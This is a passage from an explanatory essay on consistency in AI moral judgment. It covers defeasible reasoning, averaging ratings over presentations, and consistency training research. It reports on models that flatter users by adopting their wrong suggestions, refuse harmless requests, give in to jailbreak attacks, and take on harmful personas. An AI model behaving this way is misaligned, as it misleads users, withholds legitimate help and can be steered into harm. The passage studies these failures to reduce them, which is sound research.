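A consistent judge can also reverse a verdict in light of new information without changing any principle. In deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Moral reasoning is usually *defeasible*, meaning that a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. Suppose the user has promised to help the friend, and so should go. If the user then finds a stranger bleeding by the road, the user should stop. If an ambulance arrives, the user should go after all.

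The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways this can happen. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion. For example, the bleeding stranger is a reason not to go straight to the friend's house. An *undercutting* defeater removes the support for a conclusion without supporting its opposite. If the stranger turns out to be an actor in a film, the blood is no longer evidence of an injury. A model that ignored such facts would be over-invariant.

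But a defeasible conclusion should depend on everything the reasoner knows at the end. If the user learns the same facts in a different order, the final advice should be the same, unless the order itself is informative.

One case from formal theories of defeasible reasoning comes close to excusing an order effect. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A reasoner who applies the rule about Quakers first concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the other rule. Starting with the rule about Republicans gives the opposite result. Default logic, a well-known theory of reasoning with exceptions, permits either conclusion, so a reasoner whose answer depends on the order breaks none of its rules. A more cautious reasoner draws neither conclusion.

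Balanced moral reasons could affect a model in the same way. But permission to reach either conclusion is not evidence for the one reached, and the order in which the rules are applied is not evidence about whether Nixon was a pacifist. A model can also respond cautiously, by saying that the reasons are closely balanced and what further information would make one side stronger.

### Are value conflicts just a sign of incomplete theory?

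Someone who thinks a moral judge should be fully consistent can reply that value conflicts only show that our moral theories are unfinished. When two well-supported scientific theories conflict, scientists look for a better theory rather than conclude that nature contradicts itself, and moral philosophers could do the same.

Queloz quotes a reply from Williams and David Wiggins. They argue that physicists and chemists can hope to find hidden order because they study a level of reality that ordinary observation doesn't reach. In their view, ethics has no such level because its subject is a mixed collection of human concerns, many of which conflict, and there is no reason to expect a secret principle that orders them.

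This doesn't fully answer the objection, because moral rules can improve without any hidden discovery. "Keep your patients' secrets" and "protect people from violence" conflict when a patient threatens to kill someone. A rule specifying when a therapist must warn the intended victim can settle many such cases. Regret doesn't prove that obligations conflict either. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life may deeply regret the loss without having failed in any duty.

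However, almost any set of rules can become consistent if we add enough exceptions. Queloz compares this to the extra circles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's model of the heavens to patch its failures. Such exceptions also risk moral overfitting, so a more complete theory should give plausible verdicts on cases it was not designed to cover.

Neither side has shown that it is right about every conflict, and the answer affects what developers should do. If a conflict comes from an incomplete theory, a model should treat it as a sign of error, lower its confidence and look for a principle to revise. If the conflict is real, the model should keep both values and explain what each choice sacrifices. Under either view, the order in which someone lists the two values doesn't affect how much they matter.

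### Variation that answers to reasons

Together these arguments support a distinction between changes in verdict that have good reasons behind them and changes that do not. A judge may change its verdict because of a difference in the situation, in what the people involved care about, or in the available evidence, as long as someone could openly defend that difference as relevant to the verdict. For example, a judge could defend telling someone to go on to a friend's house because an ambulance has arrived, but not because the person mentioned the friend last.

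The same type of edit can be relevant to a verdict in one case and irrelevant in another. Order matters when the second message corrects the first, but not when a user lists two independent reasons. A user's opinion matters when it reveals something about their own life, but not when the facts are complete and the costs fall on someone else. To test whether a model is using such details as evidence, researchers could add the information those details might convey to the message. For example, if users tend to put their most important reason first, the message could state how important each reason is to the user and say that the order means nothing. A model that had been using the order as evidence should then give the same verdict when the reasons are swapped. If the verdict still changes, these arguments don't justify the change.

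## When does ignoring a feature of a case help a model generalize?

If the order of the reasons in a message doesn't affect the right verdict, we can make a model ignore the order by having it rate the case both ways and averaging the two ratings. Everyone with that case then gets the same rating, whichever order they used. The averaged rating is also usually more accurate, and we can calculate how much more accurate and when it would be worse.

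### Averaging over presentations

Suppose a case can reach the model in *k* presentations, such as different orders or wordings, and the right rating *t* is the same for all of them. The model rates presentation *i* at *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the average of its *k* ratings is *a*. The error of each rating has two parts:

*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *t* = (*a* − *t*) + (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *a*)

Now square both sides and average over the presentations. The cross term, 2(*a* − *t*)(*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *a*), averages zero because *a* is the average of the ratings. This leaves:

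average squared error = (*a* − *t*)² + average of (*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *a*)²

The first term on the right is the squared error of the averaged rating. The second is the spread of the original ratings, and averaging removes all of it. The algebra is the same as for bias and variance, but here it applies to one trained model and several presentations of a case.

Suppose the right rating in the promise case is 0.7. The table compares the model's original ratings with three ways of making them agree.

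| | Reasons for first | Reasons against first | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.065 |
| Average both | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.0025 |
| Copy the lower rating | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Copy the higher rating | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

Each original rating is 0.25 from the average, so the spread is 0.25² = 0.0625, which is the difference in error between the first two rows. Agreement alone doesn't reduce the error here. Copying the lower rating makes the two agree perfectly but increases the error, and copying one of the two at random gives an expected error of 0.065, the same as leaving them inconsistent. Averaging helps because one rating is too high and the other too low, so their errors mostly cancel. If the model had answered 0.6 and 0.4, both too low, averaging would only have reduced the error from 0.05 to 0.04.

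*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves the general result for a model's expected error over all cases. It also shows that, of all models that ignore the feature, the averaged model is the closest to the original, much as projection finds the nearest coherent set of probabilities. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) proves that averaging never increases the variance of the outputs and leaves their overall mean unchanged. Because the mean is unchanged, averaging does not remove an error that every presentation shares.

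The benefit is largest when training data are scarce. Elesedy and Zaidi calculate it for linear regression with normally distributed features. Suppose a model has *d* features, of which *q* are irrelevant, and learns from *n* examples whose labels have noise variance σ². If *n* is greater than *d* + 1, removing the irrelevant features from the fitted model lowers its expected squared error by

*q*σ² / (*n* − *d* − 1)

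With ten features, five of them irrelevant, and a noise variance of 0.2, the improvement from ignoring the irrelevant features is 0.05 with 31 examples but only 0.005 with 211. A model trained on more data already gives those features little weight.

### What the result assumes

The calculation for the promise case assumes that users are equally likely to send each presentation. Suppose instead that the right rating is 0.9 and nine in ten users put the supporting reasons first. The original ratings have an expected squared error of 0.025, because they are exactly right for most users, while the plain average of 0.65 has an error of 0.0625. Weighting the ratings by how often users send each presentation restores the guarantee. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 0.85, with an error of 0.0025. The developer would have to change these weights if the model were deployed to users who send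 the two presentations in different proportions.

Chen and colleagues prove that averaging does no harm on any *convex* measure of error, not just squared error. A measure is convex if the error of an average is never greater than the average of the errors. Scoring verdicts as right or wrong is not convex. Suppose a model rates three wordings of the promise case at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, and any rating above 0.5 means driving the stranger to hospital. If that is the right advice, two users in three get it. Averaging would change all three ratings to 0.38, so every user would get the wrong advice.

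A majority vote would give all three the right advice. But when the model is right on only one wording in three, a vote makes it wrong on all of them. Voting therefore improves the model's answers on cases it mostly gets right and worsens them on cases it mostly gets wrong.

The theorems also assume that any presentation of a case can be used to generate the same full set of presentations. Two orders meet this condition, because reversing either one gives the other. Paraphrases may not meet it, because if a model writes ten paraphrases of each message it receives, two users who describe the same case in different words will probably get different sets. The model's average judgments over those sets may still differ.

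### When the feature matters

The most important assumption behind averaging is that the right answer does not depend on the presentation. Suppose the two messages describe different cases, and 0.9 and 0.4 are both right. The original ratings then have no error, and averaging them to 0.65 gives each a squared error of 0.0625. Averaging adds as much error here as it would have removed if the difference between the messages were irrelevant.

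Many features fall between these extremes. For example, the order of the reasons may be weak evidence of which one matters more to the user. Let *g* be the gap between the model's two ratings and *h* the gap between the right ones. Averaging changes the squared error from

(average error)² + (*g* − *h*)²/4

to

(average error)² + *h*²/4

where the average error is the same in both. If both gaps have the same sign, averaging helps when *g* is more than twice *h*. In the promise case *g* is 0.5, so averaging helps if order should change the rating by less than 0.25. If the right ratings are 0.7 and 0.6, it reduces the error from 0.04 to 0.0025. If they are 0.8 and 0.5, it raises the error from 0.01 to 0.0225. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off for data that are only approximately invariant, where averaging reduces variance but adds bias.

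A model can generalize better by ignoring a feature that matters slightly if it would otherwise give that feature too much weight. Giving the feature the right weight would be better still, but a developer would have to know how much it matters.

### Averaging while the model is in use

A developer can average a model's answers without retraining it. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that their result applies to this practice whatever the model has learned, provided that the right answer is invariant. The main drawback is extra computation, because the model has to answer the question several times. Two reasons can be presented in only two orders, but five can be presented in 120, and each order might be worded in many ways.

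Averaging over a random sample of presentations is often enough. With *k* presentations, the expected squared error is higher than the full average's by the spread divided by *k*, so ten presentations remove 90% of the spread on average. Averaging also reduces the random variation between runs that Hägele and colleagues measured.

Advice written in words is harder to average. There may be no sensible action halfway between "drive the stranger" and "keep your promise", and the reasons given for one don't support the other. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) sketches a different procedure. The model lists perspectives or irrelevant factors that might change its answer, answers the question from each perspective, and then identifies what the answers have in common. If there are too many perspectives, the answers may share only something vacuous, such as "it depends on the circumstances". The result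 also depends on which perspectives the model thinks of, so the model could miss the one that would have exposed the problem.

Rewriting a message can also introduce errors. If a paraphrase about a promise made at gunpoint leaves out "at gunpoint", it describes a different promise, and its rating should not count towards the average. The order of messages in a conversation can matter too, because the model may first reply before it has seen the second reason, and swapping a mistake with its correction can make the mistake look like the correction.

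Taking a majority vote among several models might remove some errors that rewording cannot, but not errors that most of the models make. *FormInv* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3 on reworded mathematical statements and found 86 cases where one model was right and another wrong about the same wording. However, changing the connecting words made all four models fail at the same rate, 22.2%.

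### Missing a small change that matters

Image-recognition models can ignore too much. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could change what an image showed without changing a neural network's output. They called this failure excessive invariance. It is the opposite of a failure researchers had long known about, in which tiny, meaningless changes to an image make a network mislabel it.

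Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards as well as forwards. Its last layer contains the scores that decide the category and many other numbers that play no part in the decision. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. The researchers partly blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to choose the right label but not for using everything relevant. Similarly, if every betrayed confidence in a model's training data came with the word "secretly", the model could learn to rely on that word and miss betrayals described without it.

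Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that training a network to ignore meaningless changes can make it more likely to miss meaningful ones. They edited handwritten digits so that people read them as different digits, for example turning a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. For edits that changed few pixels, an ordinary network matched the new human label 80% of the time, while networks designed to resist small changes matched it 27% to 58% of the time. Networks trained to resist larger changes missed more of these edits.

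One network was mathematically proven to keep the correct label for at least 87% of test images, however an attacker changed them within a set limit per pixel. Researchers then edited 50 images by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it was based on the original labels, even for images that the edits had turned into a different digit.

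A small edit can also change a moral case. Changing "with" to "without" in "the doctor showed students the patient's photographs with consent" should probably reverse the verdict. Rewriting the original sentence as "after getting permission, the physician used pictures of the patient in a class" changes most of the words but few of the morally relevant facts. A developer who trained a model to ignore all edits of one or two words would teach it to treat consent as irrelevant.

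Counting words is a crude measure of similarity, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any with a different one, we could label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. Similarly, a complete rule for deciding which differences between cases are morally irrelevant would solve much of the problem of moral judgment. Developers can remove an order effect without a complete rule, but they need to train the model to ignore only changes they have good reason to consider irrelevant.

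Psychological findings alone can't settle which features a model should ignore. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that people's verdicts shift with the framing of outcomes, the emotional salience of the case, the closeness of the relationship and how directly someone acts. A difference in framing alone is usually a poor reason for a different verdict, so a model should usually ignore it. But closeness can be a good reason, since people may owe more to a friend than to a stranger, and a model that ignored it would probably judge some cases wrongly.

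### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Image researchers also disputed whether a network must lose ordinary accuracy to resist small changes to an image. The usual method for building resistance, *adversarial training*, repeatedly finds the small change that most increases the network's error and trains the network to give the right label anyway. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that the two goals could inherently conflict, even with unlimited data.

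In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, one strong clue points to the right label 95% of the time, and many weak clues together identify it more than 99% of the time. An attacker can make the weak clues point to the wrong label by shifting each one slightly. A classifier that relies on the weak clues is almost always wrong under this attack, while one that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy in this setting can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

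Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues objected in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that judgment can be both accurate and robust, as people show, because the usual changes to images are too small for them to notice. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) supports this by proving that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the categories are far enough apart. But Raghunathan and colleagues also showed that extra training examples can make a learner with limited data less accurate, even when all of those examples are correct.

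Suppose a model rates the urgency of a message by adding a weight for a serious injury and a weight for capital letters. The right weights are 1 and 0, but the model has not been trained on either feature, and both weights start at 0. It is then trained on a message that has both features and a correct rating of 1. If training produces the smallest weights that fit, both become 0.5. The weight for injuries improves, but the model now treats capital letters as a sign of urgency. Its expected squared error rises if the two features vary independently and the use of capitals has more than three times the variance of injuries.

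This doesn't contradict the averaging theorem. Averaging combines a trained model's outputs without changing its weights, whereas training on extra versions of a case changes the weights, which can change the model's answers to other cases.

Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the loss with unlabelled data. In *robust self-training*, an ordinary network first learns from the labelled images and then labels a large set of unlabelled ones. A second network trains on both sets, learning to give the same labels when the images change slightly. The unlabelled images help keep its labels for unaltered images close to those of the first network. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

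| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Training for agreement on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The third method trained the network to give consistent outputs for the unlabelled images and their altered versions, but not to match any labels for them. It improved resistance to attack but had the lowest ordinary accuracy in the table. If this carries over to moral judgment, developers who train a model for consistency should also train it to keep its good verdicts.

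The effect also depends on the type of change. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to resist small rotations and shifts, ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Reversing the order of two independent reasons may be more like a rotation than like an attack on thousands of pixels, because there are only two versions and the facts stay the same. But this is an analogy, and we can't infer from image experiments how a language model would respond.

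In later work, robust image networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks published up to 2024 with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, depending on the benchmark. The gap had narrowed over time but remained substantial. In theory, the loss depends on the setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training reduces accuracy in one setting even with unlimited data, but not in a simpler version of that setting.

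Networks may seem less robust than they are partly because the tests are flawed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger networks and more data. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. To score 100%, a network would have to give those images their original labels anyway, ignoring changes that people can see.

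Whether a model is worse off without a shortcut such as "go with the first reason" also depends on where it will be used. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the tension between accuracy and robustness as a conflict over which features to ignore. Any clue that predicts the answer can make a model more accurate on familiar data, but a robust model has to ignore clues that stop working when conditions change.

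### Missed edits and needless refusals

Language models can miss small changes even when they haven't been trained for consistency. The best-known tests edit a famous puzzle so that its answer changes. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) used an altered version in which the contestant should not switch, and several models still recommended switching.

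*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) presents a collection of "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles that a minimal edit makes trivial. The puzzle writers had to check that large models still gave the original solution, and try another edit if the models did not. Because the writers selected puzzles that caused this failure, the collection shows that the failure exists but not how common it is. The models have also probably seen the original puzzles many times, so they may be repeating memorized answers. They could do the same with an edited trolley problem, but an ordinary quarrel between colleagues has no famous answer for them to repeat.

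People miss edits too, so a fair test needs a human comparison. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests both people and models on riddles paired with edited versions. In one riddle, 7 of 10 peaches are taken away and you now have 7, because you took them. In the edited version, you have 10 peaches and 3 are taken away, so subtraction explains why you have 7. Moral tests could use pairs like the 73 in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), one of which contrasts "lying to save innocent lives" with "lying to save your public face". That study used the pairs to locate the parts of models that respond to moral content, but they could also show whether a verdict changes when it should.

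Needless refusal is a more everyday form of over-invariance. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but a model may refuse because the question resembles one about killing an animal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains how this can happen when developers strengthen a model's safety training. The model learns to refuse more of the harmful requests, but it also starts refusing harmless requests with similar wording. Its responses are then consistent across requests that should get different answers.

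Needless refusal is a largely avoidable side effect. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. These rates barely correlated with how often the models complied with harmful requests (*r* = −0.03), and several models rarely complied with harmful requests. The models that refused too much seemed to react to alarming words without considering what the user wanted. The lack of correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model, because the 21 models also differ in ability and training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models scored close to the maximum on the classic tests of needless refusal, so harder pairs of requests are now more informative.

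*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes that models ignore details about the user only where those details should not affect the answer. Testing this requires pairs of cases where the verdict should stay the same, such as when two independent reasons swap places, and pairs where it should change, such as when "with consent" becomes "without consent".

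## How does consistency training work, and does it harm robustness?

Developers can also use consistency training, which teaches a model to respond consistently to pairs of inputs that should get the same answer. The model then doesn't have to answer several versions of each question. This training can greatly reduce sycophancy, but in some experiments models also became worse at mathematics, refused more harmless requests or became less responsive to users who were right.

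### One objective and three choices

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, describe these methods with a general formula from earlier work by David Africa and Arathi Mani:

loss = average of *d*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>))

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are two versions of the same question, *f* is what should match between them, such as the model's answers or internal activations, and *d* measures how far apart the two results are. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of *d* over many questions. Suppose one version is the promise question and the other adds "I think I should keep my promise." If the model rates driving the stranger to hospital 0.8 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, and *d* is the squared difference, this pair contributes (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09.

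A developer therefore has to choose what varies between the two versions, what must agree, and how to measure disagreement. Whatever the developer varies is assumed to be irrelevant, and training doesn't test that assumption. If one version described a promise made freely and the other a promise made at gunpoint, training would reduce the loss just as readily, by teaching the model to ignore coercion. Even the user's opinion, "I think I should keep my promise", may be relevant if the user has seen how badly the stranger is hurt.

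The formula also doesn't specify what the shared answer should be, so a model that rated every case 0.5 would have zero loss. The main methods avoid this by holding fixed the model's original response to one version, the *clean* prompt, and training only its response to the other, the *wrapped* prompt. This copies the clean rating onto the wrapped prompt instead of averaging the two ratings, so it increases the error whenever the clean rating is less accurate.

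Irpan, Turner and colleagues acknowledge in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) that their consistency training methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and could make it consistently unsafe if it doesn't. Africa and Mani found that consistency training increased sycophancy in models that were already sycophantic.

### Copying the clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method that makes the model's written answers agree. For the promise question, *bias-augmented consistency training* has three steps:

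1. The developer writes the clean question and a wrapped copy that adds "I think I should keep my promise."
2. The model, before any of this training, answers the clean question. Suppose it recommends driving the stranger to hospital.
3. The developer trains the model to give that same answer to the wrapped question.

The last step is ordinary *fine-tuning*, or further training on a fixed set of examples. It minimizes

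loss = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | wrapped question, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the *t*-th word of the clean answer. Suppose the answer is the single word "drive", and the model gives it a probability of 0.4 after reading the user's opinion. The loss is then 0.92. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

Consistency training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, which is useful for moral questions. But if the model's answer to the clean question is wrong, it learns to repeat the mistake to users who disagree. The method can also hide that a case is close. Suppose the model recommends driving in 55% of its answers to the clean question. If the developer always uses the model's most probable answer as the target, fine-tuning pushes the probability of "drive" towards 100%. Using many sampled answers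 as targets would keep it near 55%.

Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of biased reasoning and found that training against one of them also reduced the other eight. They also point out that the method needs a prompt without the bias. This is a problem for order effects, because a list of options always has some order, as do two reasons in a message. A developer could use the average of the ratings for both orders as the target, but written advice has no obvious average.

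### Matching internal activations

Irpan and colleagues developed *activation consistency training*, which compares a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally, as it reads the two prompts. They first tried replacing a small model's activations on wrapped prompts with those from the matching clean prompts. This raised the share of cases in which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in only one layer raised it from 49% to 65%.

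They then trained models to produce the clean activations without this help, by minimizing

loss = average over *l* and *t* of ‖*h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub>(wrapped) − *h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub>(clean)‖²

where *h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub> is the list of numbers at layer *l* and position *t* in the text. The clean activations come from the original model and stay fixed. If each list had only two numbers, (2, 1) for the clean prompt and (2, 3) for the wrapped one, the squared distance would be 4.

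Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues compared activations at every position, so they compared only those for the text after the added opinion. In "I think I should keep my promise. A stranger needs to get to hospital. What should I do?", these are the activations for the last two sentences. Those sentences are the same in the prompts with and without the opinion, so any difference in their activations comes from the opinion before them. If the user gave the opinion at the end, there would be almost nothing to compare.

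### Correcting the model's own answers

Bias-augmented training uses answers that the model originally wrote without seeing an opinion. In use, the model has to continue whatever answer it has begun. If it begins with "Since your promise matters so much to you", the training examples may never have covered how to continue.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this by training the model on the answers it currently gives. One copy of the model, the student, reads the wrapped question and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, stays frozen and reads the clean question. It doesn't write anything, but calculates how probable it finds each word of the student's answer. For word *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, the disagreement is

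*δ*<sub>*t*</sub> = log *P*<sub>student</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | wrapped question, earlier words) − log *P*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | clean question, earlier words)

Training makes a word less likely when *δ*<sub>*t*</sub> is positive, meaning that the student gives the word a higher probability than the teacher does. Suppose the student, whose prompt includes the user's opinion, answers "keep" with probability 0.6 and "drive" with probability 0.4, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The disagreement is 1.79 when the student writes "keep" and −0.81 when it writes "drive". Its average is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student learns to answer "keep" one time in ten. The main drawback is that the model has to write new answers throughout training.

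The teacher can also receive more information than the student. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, the teacher received a relevant safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student received only a request for a snack recipe. The aim was to train the student to mention such facts unprompted. On new kinds of hazard, on-policy training worked better than fine-tuning for two of three models and equally well for the third. A developer could try the same method with moral considerations that a model has learned but often fails to apply. However, the training can make a model too cautious. One of the three models became less likely to answer harmless questions about similar topics, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

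### Less sycophancy and fewer successful attacks

Han and colleagues tested sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. On average, three models chose that answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning and 8.1% after on-policy training.

These figures include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Without any suggestion, they chose the same wrong answer about 5.7% of the time. The suggestion therefore added 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after fine-tuning and 2.4 after on-policy training. The rate without a suggestion barely changed with training, so the training made the models resist suggestions without making them better or worse at the questions.

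In one example, a user cited an expert who had supposedly named saturated fat as a risk factor for lung cancer. The fine-tuned model mentioned a study that supported a different option, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but chose saturated fat because the expert had. The model trained on-policy cited the study and chose the supplements.

Irpan and colleagues compared the two earlier methods on five Google models. The models avoided a user's wrong suggestion 3 to 13 percentage points more often after bias-augmented training, and 1 to 15 points more often after activation training. Their scores on ordinary general-knowledge questions rose or fell by at most 2.5 points.

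Both studies also tested resistance to attacks, meaning attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. On one test, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 68% to 3% after bias-augmented training, but only to 52% after activation training. Han and colleagues used attackers that adapted to each model. These succeeded on 94% to 100% of harmful requests before training. After fine-tuning, the rates for the three models were 17%, 12% and 0%, and after on-policy training they were 0%, 1% and 0%. (The paper's main text gives an average of 5% for fine-tuning, which is lower than its detailed results imply.)

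### What happens to other abilities?

Training against attacks made some models much worse at mathematics. The table gives Han and colleagues' results for the models they trained this way on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After on-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
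| gpt-oss-20b | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

Han and colleagues report in their summary that fine-tuning causes a drop of 28 points, which on-policy training largely avoids. But the results varied by model. Under fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b lost 84 points, and on-policy training prevented almost all of that loss. On-policy training made little difference for Qwen3-8B, which lost 22 points under one method and 23 under the other.

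Both methods used the same pairs of prompts and aimed at the same clean behaviour, so consistency itself can't explain the collapse of gpt-oss-20b. Training on the model's own answers may not explain the whole difference between the methods, because fine-tuning this model also used a learning rate ten times higher and went through the data nine times instead of five. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and fewer passes might have done less damage.

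The training data matter too. The attack experiments used only 100 harmful requests, all of which the model was supposed to refuse. A model that practises only refusing may get worse at following a long calculation. In the sycophancy experiments, some early training answers for gpt-oss-20b had no reasoning before the conclusion. The model learned to skip its reasoning and its performance collapsed, so the researchers removed those examples.

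Irpan and colleagues provide a clearer test of the data's effect. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy, once with its own answers to the clean questions and once with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Gemini scored 90.3% on general-knowledge questions before training, 89.1% after training on its own answers, and 66.4% after training on the older model's. The drop in general knowledge therefore came mostly from imitating a weaker model. Training on the model's own current answers avoids this, although the advantage was less clear in the attack experiments, where the older answers came from models more recent than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

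Needless refusals are harder to avoid. After bias-augmented training against attacks, the share of harmless requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell from 90% to 78% in one test and from 98% to 73% in another. Both tests use requests that look harmful, so the effect on ordinary users would be smaller. Irpan and colleagues also report that other training settings improved safety less but reduced helpfulness less, and they expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help. Gemma 3 27B lost less helpfulness. The success rate of attacks on it fell from 76% to 11%, while the share of harmless requests it answered stayed at 93% in the first test and fell from 97% to 89% in the second.

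Irpan and colleagues warn that models may learn to ignore too much, and that their own tests could have missed a loss of attention to detail. That loss would be serious in a moral adviser, because a single word can change the right judgment about a case.

### When training against one failure worsens another

Gautam and colleagues tested whether training against one kind of failure helps with others. One of the failures was a model's tendency to produce distressed-sounding replies when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. A second model rated this apparent frustration from 0 to 10 across 20 rounds of rejection. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B. The sycophancy column shows what share of the original effect of users' suggestions remained after training.

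| Trained against | Sycophancy remaining | Successful attacks | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.5 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.9 |
| Attacks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.8 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.5 |

Training a model against frustration nearly eliminated it but raised the success rate of attacks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is wrong when it should refuse. Similarly, a model that learned to stand by its advice when a user keeps complaining might also stand by it when the user finally mentions an important fact.

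Training Gemma 3 27B against attacks reduced its sycophancy by more than half. Gautam and colleagues think sycophancy is similar to giving in to attacks, since in both a confident but misleading context pushes the model in the wrong direction. But the training didn't make the model any better at resisting the attacks themselves, so it is unclear what it learned. The sycophancy row also comes from a different training method than the other two rows, and all three come from a single model.

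In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues put biographical facts about a historical or fictional figure into the prompt and asked the model its name and some moral questions. With 32 facts, a model without consistency training usually took on the identity, whether the figure was Stalin or Marie Curie. Its moral answers averaged 11 out of 100 when the figure was harmful and 90 when the figure was benign. The researchers then used facts about Hitler to train the model to answer as it would without them.

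With bias-augmented training, the model never took on the identity of any of the 44 figures, and its moral answers always scored 100. Another method, which matches activations in a particular part of each layer, also stopped the model from taking on identities, but it lowered the average moral score for the benign figures from 90 to 60. The two versions were equally consistent in ignoring the biography, so only the moral scores showed that one had become worse. General-knowledge scores barely changed in any of Gautam and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both this loss and the rise in successful attacks.

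### Treating opposed political topics alike

Most of these results concern factual questions or safety. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to value judgments. The researchers paired topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and asked models to do the same thing with each, such as criticize it. In one test, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of criticisms of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a religion and offered a narrower critique.

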